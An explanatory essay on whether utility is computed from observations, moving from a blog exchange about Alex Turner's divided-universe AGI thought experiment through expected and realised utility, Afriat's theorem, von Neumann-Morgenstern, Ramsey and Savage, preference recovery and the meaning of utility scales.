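# Is utility computed from observations, or does it carry information of its own?

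## What does it mean to say that utility is computed from observations?

In economics and decision theory, utility is a number that represents where an option or result ranks in someone's preferences, with higher numbers for what the person prefers more. Economists use these numbers to describe and predict how buyers, savers and voters behave. Philosophers use them mainly to work out what it is reasonable to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The orthodox answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that an agent (usually a person, but in principle anything that can deliberate and act) should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by the agent's own standards.

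People who accept this rule can still disagree about what the numbers are. A utility might be a summary of what someone chooses, a quantity in the person's mind, or a measure of how well the world is going by the person's standards, including parts of the world the person will never see. This disagreement quickly comes up in an exchange in the comments under a blog post.

### A universe in two halves

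In the post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* (2021), Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, asked whether a powerful machine with the wrong goals would endanger people in every possible environment. He imagined someone who writes a utility function for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. The AGI works in the right half of a universe and its maker lives in the left half. Once the maker has specified the function, neither half can affect the other.

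Both parties nevertheless have preferences about the whole. Turner gave each of them a utility function over complete histories of the universe, and for simplicity he made the functions additive across the halves. For a history *h* with a left part and a right part, this means:

u(h) = u_left(h_left) + u_right(h_right)

Nothing the AGI does can change the left half, so that half adds the same constant to the expected utility of every option and doesn't affect their ranking. An AGI that judges its acts by their causal effects therefore has no reason to seek power over the people on the left. This was Turner's main conclusion, though he added that getting the AGI to do good in its own half would remain hard. After the handover, the right half is likewise a constant in every choice the maker faces. The maker can make that half better or worse only through the original decision about which function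 to give the AGI.

The argument about utility began when Turner, describing the set-up, wrote, "The only information you have about the other half is your utility." A commenter replied that this made no sense under any model of utility they knew. The commenter saw utility as "a synthetic calculation from observations about the state of the universe", not as a separate thing that could carry information. If that is right, a place that provides no observations can contribute nothing to the calculation.

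Turner granted that the set-up was magical and that he was not proposing it as possible in the actual universe. He then restated the idea without the word "information". If the maker has beliefs about the AGI's starting state and knows how the right half evolves from any starting state, the maker can assign a probability to each possible history of the right half. The maker can then calculate an expected utility for the joint history by weighting the utility of each history by its probability and adding these up, without seeing anything on the other side. Turner compared this with a more familiar preference. He would rather start a universe that becomes full of human flourishing than one that fills with suffering, even though he might not observe the results of either decision.

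The commenter did not quite agree. As the commenter now understood it, the maker influences an AI and so feels justified in imagining a nicer future for places no one can know about. The commenter suspected that, for most people, it would be cleaner to talk about the utility of a "perceived/expected state" of the universe than about a joint utility over several universes. But part of the same comment supports Turner. The commenter could watch many places within reach but does not, and the commenter's "utility-from-imagination" is the same for those places as for the truly inaccessible ones. The divided universe is then an extreme case of something ordinary, since most of what people care about is out of sight at any given moment, and a parent still cares about a child who has left the room.

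Turner and an objector later disputed the word "lower-stakes" in the same thread. Turner held that the stakes are lower in the right half because the machine there cannot kill its maker, and because most mistakes in specifying its goals would leave that half merely worthless. The objector answered that the utility function already includes the stakes. A badly specified machine in the right half reduces the maker's utility to the extent that the maker cares about that half, so calling the stakes low only gives it a small weight. Turner could reply that the right half starts without people, so a failed machine there mostly forfeits a good future, whereas a failed machine on the left could also destroy an existing civilisation. How much this difference matters does depend on the weights, as the objector said. But the objector also assumed that events the maker will never observe can lower the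 maker's utility, which the first commenter found hard to accept.

### Acts, states, outcomes and a decision table

Much of the disagreement comes from the single word "utility", which the participants used for different quantities. A few definitions help to separate them.

A **preference** is a comparative attitude or disposition that ranks one option above, below or level with another. Theorists disagree about which it is. According to the theory of revealed preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices and is distinct from them.

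An **act** is something the agent can choose to do. A **state** is a way the world might be that doesn't depend on the agent's choice and determines what each act would lead to. An **outcome** is whatever the utility function assigns a number to, such as a holiday, an experience, or, in Turner's example, a whole history of the universe. In a simple decision problem, each combination of an act and a state gives one outcome. A **credence** is the agent's degree of belief that a given state obtains, usually represented by a probability. A **utility function** *u* gives preferred outcomes higher numbers, so u(A) is less than or equal to u(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A.

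A gardener is about to leave an island for good and will never have news of it again. She has one tray of seedlings left and wants the island to have trees after she has gone. The shore has better soil, but a winter storm would wash away anything planted there. The hill has poor soil but is beyond the reach of any storm. Her credence that a storm will come is 0.2. In the table, the number after each outcome is its utility to her.

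| Act | No storm (credence 0.8) | Storm (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant on the shore | Large grove: 10 | No trees: 0 | 8 |
| Plant on the hill | Small grove: 6 | Small grove: 6 | 6 |

The **expected utility** of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. For the shore this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and for the hill it is 6 whatever happens. This calculation assumes that the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, which a ranking of the three outcomes alone would not guarantee. By the standard rule, she should plant on the shore, and she does.

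Suppose the storm comes. The **realised utility** of her act is the utility of the outcome that actually occurs, whether or not anyone learns of it, and here it is 0. Planting on the hill would have realised 6. The gardener, by now on another continent, still believes there is probably a large grove. Her expected utility was 8 when she chose, and because no news has reached her, she would calculate the same figure today. Both numbers are correct, since 8 is the expected utility given her preferences and evidence, and 0 is the utility of the actual outcome under the same preferences.

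Expected and realised utility also respond to different things. If an old fisherman had told her that storms come every other winter, her credence might have risen to 0.5. The expected utility of the shore would then have fallen to 5, and she would have planted on the hill. (At a credence of 0.4, both acts have an expected utility of 6.) His remark would not have changed the weather or how much she wants trees. The storm changes the realised utility, but it doesn't change the expected utility until somebody tells her about it.

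### Which utility the two disputants had in mind

Given this distinction, the commenter's description fits expected utility fairly well, because an agent forms credences from observations and uses them in the calculation. But the calculation also needs a utility function, which observation does not supply. The gardener could not have learned from the weather that a small grove is worth 6 to her when a large one is worth 10. A second gardener with the same evidence, who thought a small grove almost as good as a large one, might value it at 9 and plant on the hill.

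Realised utility is not computed from observations, because it depends on whether the storm came, and the gardener's observations do not show that. One can deny that realised utility exists, or that it should be called utility, but either denial needs an argument about what people's preferences are directed at. The fact that agents have to work with the evidence they have does not establish either one.

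The phrase "perceived/expected state" leaves this choice open. If the relevant state is the perceived one, the island no longer counts towards the gardener's utility from the day she sails, and she has no reason to care where she plants beyond whatever satisfaction she takes with her. If it is the expected one, the island still counts, and the commenter's position comes close to Turner's reply, which also relied on beliefs about places that nobody on the maker's side can see. A smaller technical point is that the utility of an expected state can differ from expected utility. Suppose that a large grove is 100 trees. The expected number of trees on the shore is then 80, although no possible outcome contains 80 trees. The gardener might value a grove of 80 at 9.5, because the last twenty trees matter little to her, while the expected utility of planting on the shore remains 8. Decision theorists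 use expected utility, evaluating each possible outcome before taking the average.

Turner also changes his claim during the exchange. In his original remark, the maker's utility is supposed to be *information* about the other half. It would have to be realised utility, because the maker computes expected utility from beliefs it already has and learns nothing new by doing so. The maker would then need some way to find out the value of realised utility. Turner's set-up rules this out for nearly all of history, because neither party observes any utility information about the other half until the end of time. His reply to the commenter defends a different claim, that one can evaluate histories one will never see. That may well be true, but it would not show that utility carries any information from the places it concerns.

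### Computed by whom, and from what?

The phrase "computed from observations" is also ambiguous about who is observing. The commenter meant an agent who looks at the world and works out how good things are. An economist would more naturally take the phrase to describe an outsider who watches the agent and infers the agent's utility function.

The two computations have different inputs and outputs. Suppose an outsider sees the gardener plant on the shore. If the outsider also knows that her credence in a storm is 0.2, assumes that she maximises expected utility, and fixes the scale by putting no trees at 0 and a large grove at 10, then it follows that a small grove is worth no more than 8 to her. Further choices would narrow the range, and representation theorems state the conditions under which preferences determine a complete utility function. The outsider is therefore computing the utility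 function itself, from observations of the gardener. When the gardener calculates, she already has her utility function, and she uses observations of soil and weather to compute the expected utility of each of her acts.

An outsider may be able to infer a person's utility function by observing them, even if that function doesn't depend only on what the person observes. For example, a lawyer who reads successive drafts of a client's will can learn a good deal about how the client ranks the possible bequests, and could in principle assign utilities to them. Yet the client will observe none of these outcomes, because they all come after the client's death. So the fact that economists can recover utility from choices is not evidence that utility depends only on what the chooser perceives. The reverse case is also possible. A hermit who cares only about feeling warm could judge each evening entirely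 by sensation, with no outsider there to infer anything from how the hermit tends the fire.

One question is whether a utility function computed from a person's choices merely describes those choices or measures something in the person that helps to produce them. Another is what utility can depend on, and in particular whether a storm on an island that the gardener will never hear of again can affect her utility or only the trees. If utility can depend on such events, a third question is whether anyone can learn about them from it. The gardener's realised utility fell to 0 in the storm, but she still believed that her grove was there.

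## How is a utility function computed from someone's choices?

Early theorists of utility took it to be something people feel, and used it to explain what people choose. Between 1789 and 1938, economists gradually came to compute utility from choices instead.

### From pleasure to purchases

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, and the later utilitarians John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that A has greater utility than B if A results in more pleasure or happiness. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure as the unit of measurement. He also imagined an instrument, the hedonimeter, that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment.

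No such instrument existed, and around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists could do without one. An economist can predict which of two baskets of goods a shopper will take by knowing only which she ranks higher. Any numbers that increase as she moves up her ranking will serve as her utilities. John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on this basis in 1934. They replaced the pleasure a person gets from one more loaf with the amount of another good the person would give up for it.

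An observer cannot see a ranking either. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what people buy. A shopper who buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y reveals a preference for x, so she should not buy y on another day when x is within her budget. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) reports that Samuelson thought this condition was sufficient to recover a utility function. Recovery also requires ruling out longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, and Hendrik Houthakker later supplied the condition that does so.

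Houthakker worked with a complete demand function, which gives the basket a shopper would buy at every possible set of prices. Real records contain a limited number of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use such records.

### Afriat: a utility function from a list of purchases

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese, in any quantities she likes. When both cost 1 per unit, she buys four units of each, written (4, 4). Later the price of cheese doubles, and she buys four units of bread and one of cheese, or (4, 1).

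| Prices of bread and cheese | Cost of (4, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | Basket she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 5 | (4, 4) |
| (1, 2) | 12 | 6 | (4, 1) |

On the first occasion she could have bought (4, 1) and had 3 left over. If she always wants a little more of something, she must rank (4, 4) strictly higher, since otherwise she would have done better to buy (4, 1) and spend the remaining 3 on more. On the second occasion (4, 4) cost twice what she spent, so that purchase is no evidence of how she ranks the two baskets.

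The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is the consistency condition that generalises this reasoning. x R y means that y cost no more than x when she bought x, and x P y means that y cost strictly less. Her purchases satisfy GARP if no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ ends with xₖ P x₁. Here (4, 4) P (4, 1) holds, but no chain leads back from (4, 1) to (4, 4), so she passes. She would have failed if, at the second prices, she had bought (1, 6) for 13 when (4, 4) cost 12. At the first prices she had bought (4, 4) when (1, 6) cost less, at 7, so each basket would have to be strictly better than the other.

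Any shopper who maximises a utility function that increases with every good satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem adds that the condition is also sufficient. In the version that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, present, the following four statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference relation fits the purchases. "Locally non-satiated" means that, however good a basket is, there is a slightly different one that is better.
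2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers that solve a set of inequalities, now known as the Afriat inequalities.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units never become more valuable as she gets more of them.)

Without the condition about satiation, one could fit any purchases by giving every basket a utility of 0, because someone indifferent between all baskets may buy any of them.

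The Afriat inequalities contain two unknowns for each purchase *t*: the utility u_t of the basket she bought, and a positive multiplier λ_t, which is roughly the utility to her of one more unit of money on that occasion. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of basket *t* at the prices of *t*)

With two purchases there are two inequalities to solve:

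u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ × (5 − 8) = u₁ − 3λ₁

u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂ × (12 − 6) = u₂ + 6λ₂

Set both multipliers to 1 and the utility of (4, 1) to 0. The first inequality then requires u₁ to be at least 3, and the second requires it to be at most 6. Any value from 3 to 6 fits the data. For a basket with *b* units of bread and *c* units of cheese, the resulting utility function is the smaller of two linear expressions, one for each purchase:

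U(b, c) = min{u₁ + (b + c − 8), b + 2c − 6}

The expressions in *b* and *c* come from the cost of the basket at each set of prices. Any basket she could have afforded on the first occasion cost at most 8, so the first expression, and therefore the minimum, is at most u₁. The basket she chose, (4, 4), gives exactly u₁. By the same reasoning, nothing she could have afforded on the second occasion beats (4, 1).

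GARP guarantees that the inequalities have a solution, though the reason is less obvious. In the simplest case, with no ties in cost, Fostel and colleagues build a solution one purchase at a time. If the purchases satisfy GARP, at least one was made at prices where every other basket on the list would have cost more than the one she bought. In the example, this is the purchase of (4, 1). They set that purchase aside, solve the inequalities for the rest, and then give its basket a utility low enough, and a multiplier large enough, to satisfy the remaining inequalities. Ties need a longer argument, but the method still works, and the number of steps grows only with the cube of the number of purchases.

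The theorem covers any finite list of purchases made at fixed prices per unit. It does not assume that the shopper's preferences stayed the same throughout, because GARP tests whether a single set of preferences could fit the whole list. Nor does it assume that she has ever thought about utility. But the theorem doesn't identify a single ranking. Take the two extreme values for u₁ and compare baskets that she never bought:

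| Basket | Utility if u₁ = 3 | Utility if u₁ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| (6, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Both functions fit her purchases perfectly, but she prefers (6, 1) to (3, 3) under the first and the reverse under the second. Fostel and colleagues warn against "imputing too much meaning" to the function that Afriat's method constructs. In their extreme case, each basket was the cheapest on the list when the shopper bought it, and one can then solve the inequalities to rank the baskets in any order. They also note that no finite list of purchases could refute the assumptions that utility is continuous, concave and increasing, because if any non-satiated preference fits the list, so does a function with all three properties.

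### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: utility from lotteries

Unlike Afriat's shopper, who knew exactly what she was buying, the gardener who planted seedlings on her island did not know whether a storm would come. To compare the shore with the hill, she needed to know how much better a large grove was than a small one. An observer can infer the size of that difference from choices that involve risk.

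The idea that people weigh utilities by probabilities is much older than the method for measuring utilities. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should maximise the expected utility of his total wealth. He took utility to be the logarithm of wealth, so each extra coin matters less to a richer man. Lara Buchak (2016), in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, points out that this rule gives everyone the same utility function and offers no way to value prizes other than money. Each person could instead use their own function, but people may not be able to discover its exact values by introspection.

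John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by working from a person's preferences between lotteries with known probabilities. They required these preferences to satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in roughly this form:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
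- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery over A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then a chance *p* of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance *p* of A, with C otherwise.

They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. Choosing a zero and a unit makes the function unique.

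The proof also suggests a way to measure utility, known as the standard gamble. Suppose a cellist prefers a post in a national orchestra to one in a local orchestra, and prefers either to no post. An interviewer sets the utility of the national post at 1 and of no post at 0, then offers her a choice between the local post for certain and a lottery that gives her the national post with probability *p* and no post otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is 0.9 and the local post when *p* is 0.5. The interviewer narrows the range until she is indifferent, at *p* = 0.7. The utility of the local post is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

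We can also use this number to predict how she will rank lotteries that nobody has offered her. Suppose a lottery gives her an even chance of the local post or no post. By Independence, she can exchange the local post for the lottery she finds equally good, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the national post and otherwise no post. She should be indifferent between this new lottery and the original one. If she isn't, she has violated one of the axioms (or the further assumption that only the overall probabilities matter to her), and no utility function represents her preferences in this way.

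Some people break them. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, and also prefer L3 to L4, because both are risky and L3 has the larger prize. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). The second would mean 0.34 × u($2,400) is smaller than that sum, so no choice of utilities satisfies both.

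Theorists disagree about whether such people are making a mistake, but either way their preferences have no utility function of the required kind. Continuity is also open to question. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, which would break the axiom. But the same people would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, so what they say may be a poor guide to what they prefer.

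### Ramsey and Savage: credences and utilities together

The standard gamble works because the interviewer tells the cellist the probabilities. Outside an interview, people act on their own credences, so more than one combination of utilities and credences can explain a single choice. The gardener planted on the shore, where a large grove worth 10 would grow if no storm came. She might have thought a small grove was worth 6 and a storm was 20 per cent likely, or that a small grove was worth 9 and a storm was 5 per cent likely. Planting on the shore has the higher expected utility in both cases, 8 against 6 in the first and 9.5 against 9 in the second.

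Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two in 1926. His method has three steps:

1. Find an event that has a credence of one half. It should be something the person doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a distant stranger's coin lands heads. If she prefers A to B, but is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails", she must consider the two sides equally likely.
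2. Use this event to compare gaps in utility. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). The gap between A and B is therefore as large as the gap between C and D. With enough comparisons of this kind, one can build a scale.
3. Use the scale to measure her other credences. Suppose that the cellist, whose utility for the local post is 0.7, is indifferent between that post for certain and the national post if it rains in Bergen tomorrow, with no post otherwise. Her credence in rain must then be 0.7.

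The third step reverses the standard gamble by inferring the probability from the known utility. Ramsey only sketched the theorem behind his method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be why Leonard Savage's 1954 version has been much more influential.

Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and he began with credences. Offer someone the same prize either if it rains or if it snows. If she would rather stake the prize on rain, then, by Savage's definition, she considers rain more likely. He then stated axioms under which these comparisons fix a single probability for every event. The main ones require that:

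- her ranking of acts is complete and transitive;
- states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which of the two she prefers;
- she ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state occurs;
- the event on which she would rather stake a prize doesn't depend on what the prize is;
- she is not indifferent between all acts; and
- she can divide the possible states finely enough for any one part to be too unlikely to reverse a strict preference.

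Savage started with preferences that satisfy the axioms and derived one probability function and a utility function that is again unique apart from its zero and unit. Together they rank every act by its expected utility. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern, he did not need to assume known probabilities.

Savage needed strong assumptions about outcomes and acts. If the prize is an umbrella, someone may prefer to stake it on rain just because an umbrella is more useful in the rain. The outcomes therefore have to include such details, for example "having an umbrella in the rain". But Savage also assumed that, for every outcome, some act produces it in every state, and no act can produce "having an umbrella in the rain" on a dry day. According to the encyclopedia's entry on normative theories, Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that such constant acts are implausible. One of them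 would have to bring total bliss to everyone even in a state where a meteor wipes out humanity.

Savage's theorem uses preferences that go well beyond any record of behaviour, so an observer can't use it to compute utilities purely by watching. The gardener could plant on the shore or on the hill, but nothing she could do would produce a large grove whether or not a storm came. An observer could ask her how she would rank an act that did, but could never see her choose it.

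### Tests of consistency

Afriat's condition is much easier to apply to real behaviour, but some sets of choices are a poor test of it. The shopper who spent 8 on bread and cheese on the first occasion and 6 on the second could not have violated it. She could have afforded everything on the first occasion that she could afford on the second, and any basket that cost 8 at the first prices would have cost more than 6 at the second. A useful test needs overlapping budgets, each including some options that the other excludes.

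In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with more than 1,000 people. Each subject made 25 choices. For each choice, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the subject picked a point on it, which divided tokens between a red and a blue account. A random draw determined which account paid out, so the subjects were choosing between risky prospects.

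One slip in 25 rounds can break GARP, so economists usually measure how serious the violations are. They often use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the cycles disappear. For the shopper who bought (4, 4) for 8 and then (1, 6) for 13, the cycle disappears when the second budget falls just below 12, because she can then no longer afford (4, 4). Her score is 12/13, or about 0.92. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

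Choi and colleagues found that consistency scores varied markedly within and across socioeconomic groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in consistency went with 15–19 per cent more household wealth. In a 2011 version of the study, they also reported that men were more consistent than women and younger people more consistent than older ones. The link with wealth changed little when they controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results. This makes it less likely that consistency is merely a sign of a high income, but it does not show that consistent choices make people richer. A high score means that some utility function comes close to fitting someone's choices, but that function may break the Independence axiom, so the person may not be maximising expected utility.

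Another approach is to include people's mistakes in the model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes models in which a person chooses according to a hidden utility function plus random noise. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it with each choice, so the result includes how uncertain the estimate is. The tutorial also describes a method that doesn't use utility, in which a program learns to predict which of two options the person prefers. This method allows for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

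### When estimates converge on the utility behind the choices

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which preferences estimated from more and more of a person's choices converge to a unique "true" preference. Utility functions are harder to recover. An early version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (2018), shows that if a person chooses according to a utility function, an analyst can select utility functions that fit the data and approach the person's own as the data grow. The analyst must select them carefully, because other functions fit the same choices but approach something else.

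*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) illustrates the danger with an example that also works for the cellist. Her utilities for no post, the local post and the national post are 0, 0.7 and 1. Suppose an analyst's first estimate is 5, 5.7 and 6, the tenth is 5, 5.07 and 5.1, and the hundredth is 5, 5.007 and 5.01. Each estimate ranks every lottery exactly as she does. Yet the estimates converge to 5, 5 and 5, the utilities of someone who doesn't care whether she has a post. This happens even though each estimate is unique apart from its zero and unit.

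Their solution uses acts that pay different amounts of money in different states, where the analyst can assume in advance that the person prefers more to less. They also fix the utility of the smallest possible payment at 0 and of the largest at 1, so that the scale can't collapse. Under these conditions, if the estimated preferences converge to the true preferences, the estimated utilities also converge to the true utilities. For someone who maximises expected utility, the analyst can recover both the person's credences and their utility for money.

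The estimated preferences converge to the person's actual preferences if the options in the experiment eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of options in the experiment. Both the actual and the estimated preferences must also be continuous and must never rank an act below one that offers worse prospects in every state.

In a further result, Chambers and colleagues let the person sometimes choose the less preferred option by mistake, as long as the better one remains more likely to be chosen by some fixed margin. The analyst picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices. Here, the utility of a basket of goods is the quantity *q* such that the person is indifferent between that basket and one with *q* units of every good. With suitable restrictions on the possible preferences, the estimates converge to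 the true function, and there is a limit on how large the estimation error is likely to be after a given number of choices.

The guaranteed bound on the error can shrink slowly. If there are two goods, and the person's ranking of any two baskets stays the same when both are scaled by the same factor, the bound is proportional to the inverse eighth root of the number of choices, so halving it takes 256 times as many choices. The actual error may fall faster. All these convergence results assume that the person's choices come from a stable preference, which Afriat's construction doesn't require.

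## What do the computed numbers say beyond the ranking?

The cellist's utilities are 0 for no post, 0.7 for the local post and 1 for the national post. Only the 0.7 came from her answers, since the interviewer picked 0 and 1 for convenience. An interviewer who picked 20 and 120 instead would have computed 90 for the local post from the same answers. So only some statements about these numbers describe the cellist, and the rest describe the scale the interviewer chose.

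### Which statements survive a change of scale

Measurement theorists call a statement about utilities meaningful, in the sense that it describes the chooser, only if it stays true under every admissible rescaling. A rescaling is admissible if the new numbers, put through the same formula, still represent the same preferences. When the formula is expected utility, the admissible rescalings are the positive affine transformations, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and then add a constant. For example, multiplying the first interviewer's numbers by 100 and adding 20 gives the second interviewer's.

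| Option | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| No post | 0 | 20 |
| Even chance of the local post or no post | 0.35 | 55 |
| Local post | 0.7 | 90 |
| National post | 1 | 120 |

On the first scale, the gap between no post and the local post is 0.7, and the gap between the local and national posts is 0.3. On the second scale, the gaps are 70 and 30. The ratio of the gaps is 7:3 on both scales, because subtracting one utility from another cancels the added constant, and multiplying changes both gaps by the same factor.

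"Twice as good" fails the test because the ratio changes with the scale. The local post seems twice as good as an even chance of it on the first scale, but only about 1.6 times as good on the second. Adding 1 to everything on the first scale would make the national post "twice as good" as no post. Likewise, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F.

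The 7:3 ratio reflects the cellist's indifference between the local post and a gamble on the national post when the odds of winning are 7 to 3. Squaring her utilities would give 0, 0.49 and 1, which keeps the three outcomes in order, but using the squares to predict her choices would wrongly suggest that she would accept a 0.6 chance of the national post in place of the local one. An observer who had never seen her choose between lotteries would have no reason to reject the squares. For that observer, the claim that the first gap is larger would be meaningless, since the squares make it slightly smaller.

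We can roughly estimate how much information the lotteries add to the ranking. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways without ties, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The ranking carries less if some orders were unlikely to begin with, such as those in which a cellist prefers having no post. Finding the cellist's point of indifference to the nearest hundredth can add at most another 6.6 bits, because there are 99 possible values from 0.01 to 0.99. The interviewer's choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale adds nothing. Because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, a utility of 0.7 for her and 0.4 for a rival would not show that the local post matters more to her.

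### Other formulas, same preferences

Even the 7:3 ratio of the gaps depends on the formula. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that utilities are unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, assumes the expected utility formula. Suppose an observer replaces each utility *u* with 10 to the power of *u*, so that 0, 0.7 and 1 become 1, about 5 and 10. To value a lottery, this observer raises each new utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. A 0.7 chance of the national post then has a value of 10^0.7 × 1^0.3, or about 5, the same as the local post. The new method ranks every lottery as before, but the gaps are now about 4 and 5, so the first is now the smaller. The cellist is indifferent at odds of 7 to 3 whichever formula the observer uses.

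In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda used an alternative formula to raise a difficulty about belief. He pointed out that preferences that satisfy the representation theorems also fit credences that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility formula.

In his example, each probability *p* becomes 9*p* + 1. The gardener's credences of 0.8 in no storm and 0.2 in a storm turn into 8.2 and 2.8. Certainty has the value 10, although 8.2 and 2.8 add up to 11, so these numbers are not probabilities even on a stretched scale. To value an act, one multiplies each utility by the new credence, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results:

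Shore: (8.2 × 10 − 10) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 72

Hill: (8.2 × 6 − 6) + (2.8 × 6 − 6) = 54

These values are nine times the expected utilities, which are 8 and 6. Every other act's value is also nine times its expected utility, so no choice the gardener could make would distinguish Zynda's description from the usual one.

Edward Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, extends the example in a draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (2026). He sets out six packages of credences, utilities and a way of combining them, and proves that all six yield the same preferences. His main subject is credence, and five of the packages leave the utility function unchanged. The table applies all six to the gardener. The rank-dependent and state-dependent rows each show one of many possible versions.

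| Package | Credence in no storm | Credence in a storm | How to value an act | Shore | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 0.2 | Multiply utilities by credences and add | 8 | 6 |
| Scaled | 8 | 2 | As in the standard package | 80 | 60 |
| Affine (Zynda's) | 8.2 | 2.8 | Multiply, subtract each utility once, and add | 72 | 54 |
| Multiplicative | 6.31 | 1.58 | Raise credences to the power of the utilities and multiply | 100 million | 1 million |
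| Rank-dependent | 0.64 | 0.04 | Take the worst outcome's utility and add each improvement on it, weighted by the square root of the credence in getting it | 8 | 6 |
| State-dependent | 0.5 | 0.5 | Multiply utilities by 1.6 if there is no storm and by 0.4 if there is one, then proceed as in the standard package | 8 | 6 |

Whether the six packages are different theories of the gardener or one theory in six notations depends on what credences are. Constructivists regard credences as a device for describing patterns in preferences. They count all six packages as equivalent because the preferences are the same in each. Realists think that credences are psychological quantities that help to cause preferences. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realist.

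Numerical realists hold that at most one set of numbers correctly represents someone's credences, so on their view the six packages conflict. Elliott thinks students often assume this when they first learn decision theory. He sees the same assumption in the work of the philosopher Alan Hájek, who replied to Zynda that a function that violates the probability axioms is not a probability function. Elliott agrees, but sees no reason why such a function could not represent the same credences in another way.

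Scalar realists accept the standard and scaled packages as equivalent and reject the other four. They reason about credences the way most decision theorists already reason about utilities. Multiplying every credence by 10 while keeping the utilities and the formula fixed changes no preferences, so the two scales differ only as metres and inches do. Other changes to the credences alone would generally alter some preferences.

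Structural realists, including Elliott, also count the affine and multiplicative packages as equivalent. They let the formula change with the notation. Rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end measure 5 metres. One could instead record their lengths as 10² and 10³ and multiply to get 10⁵. The rods are the same, but any physical law that involves length now needs rewriting. Hooke's law, for example, says that the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness multiplied by the distance stretched. In the new notation a distance of zero becomes 1, so the old formula would assign a force to an unstretched spring. On Elliott's view, Zynda's unfamiliar formula is likewise the old one rewritten for a new notation.

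Elliott doesn't extend this treatment to the rank-dependent package, which also includes an attitude to risk. On the usual reading, the package describes a gardener whose unusual attitude to risk exactly offsets her unusual credences. One can also read that attitude and those credences together as a more detailed account of her ordinary credences, but then the 0.64 alone is not her credence in anything.

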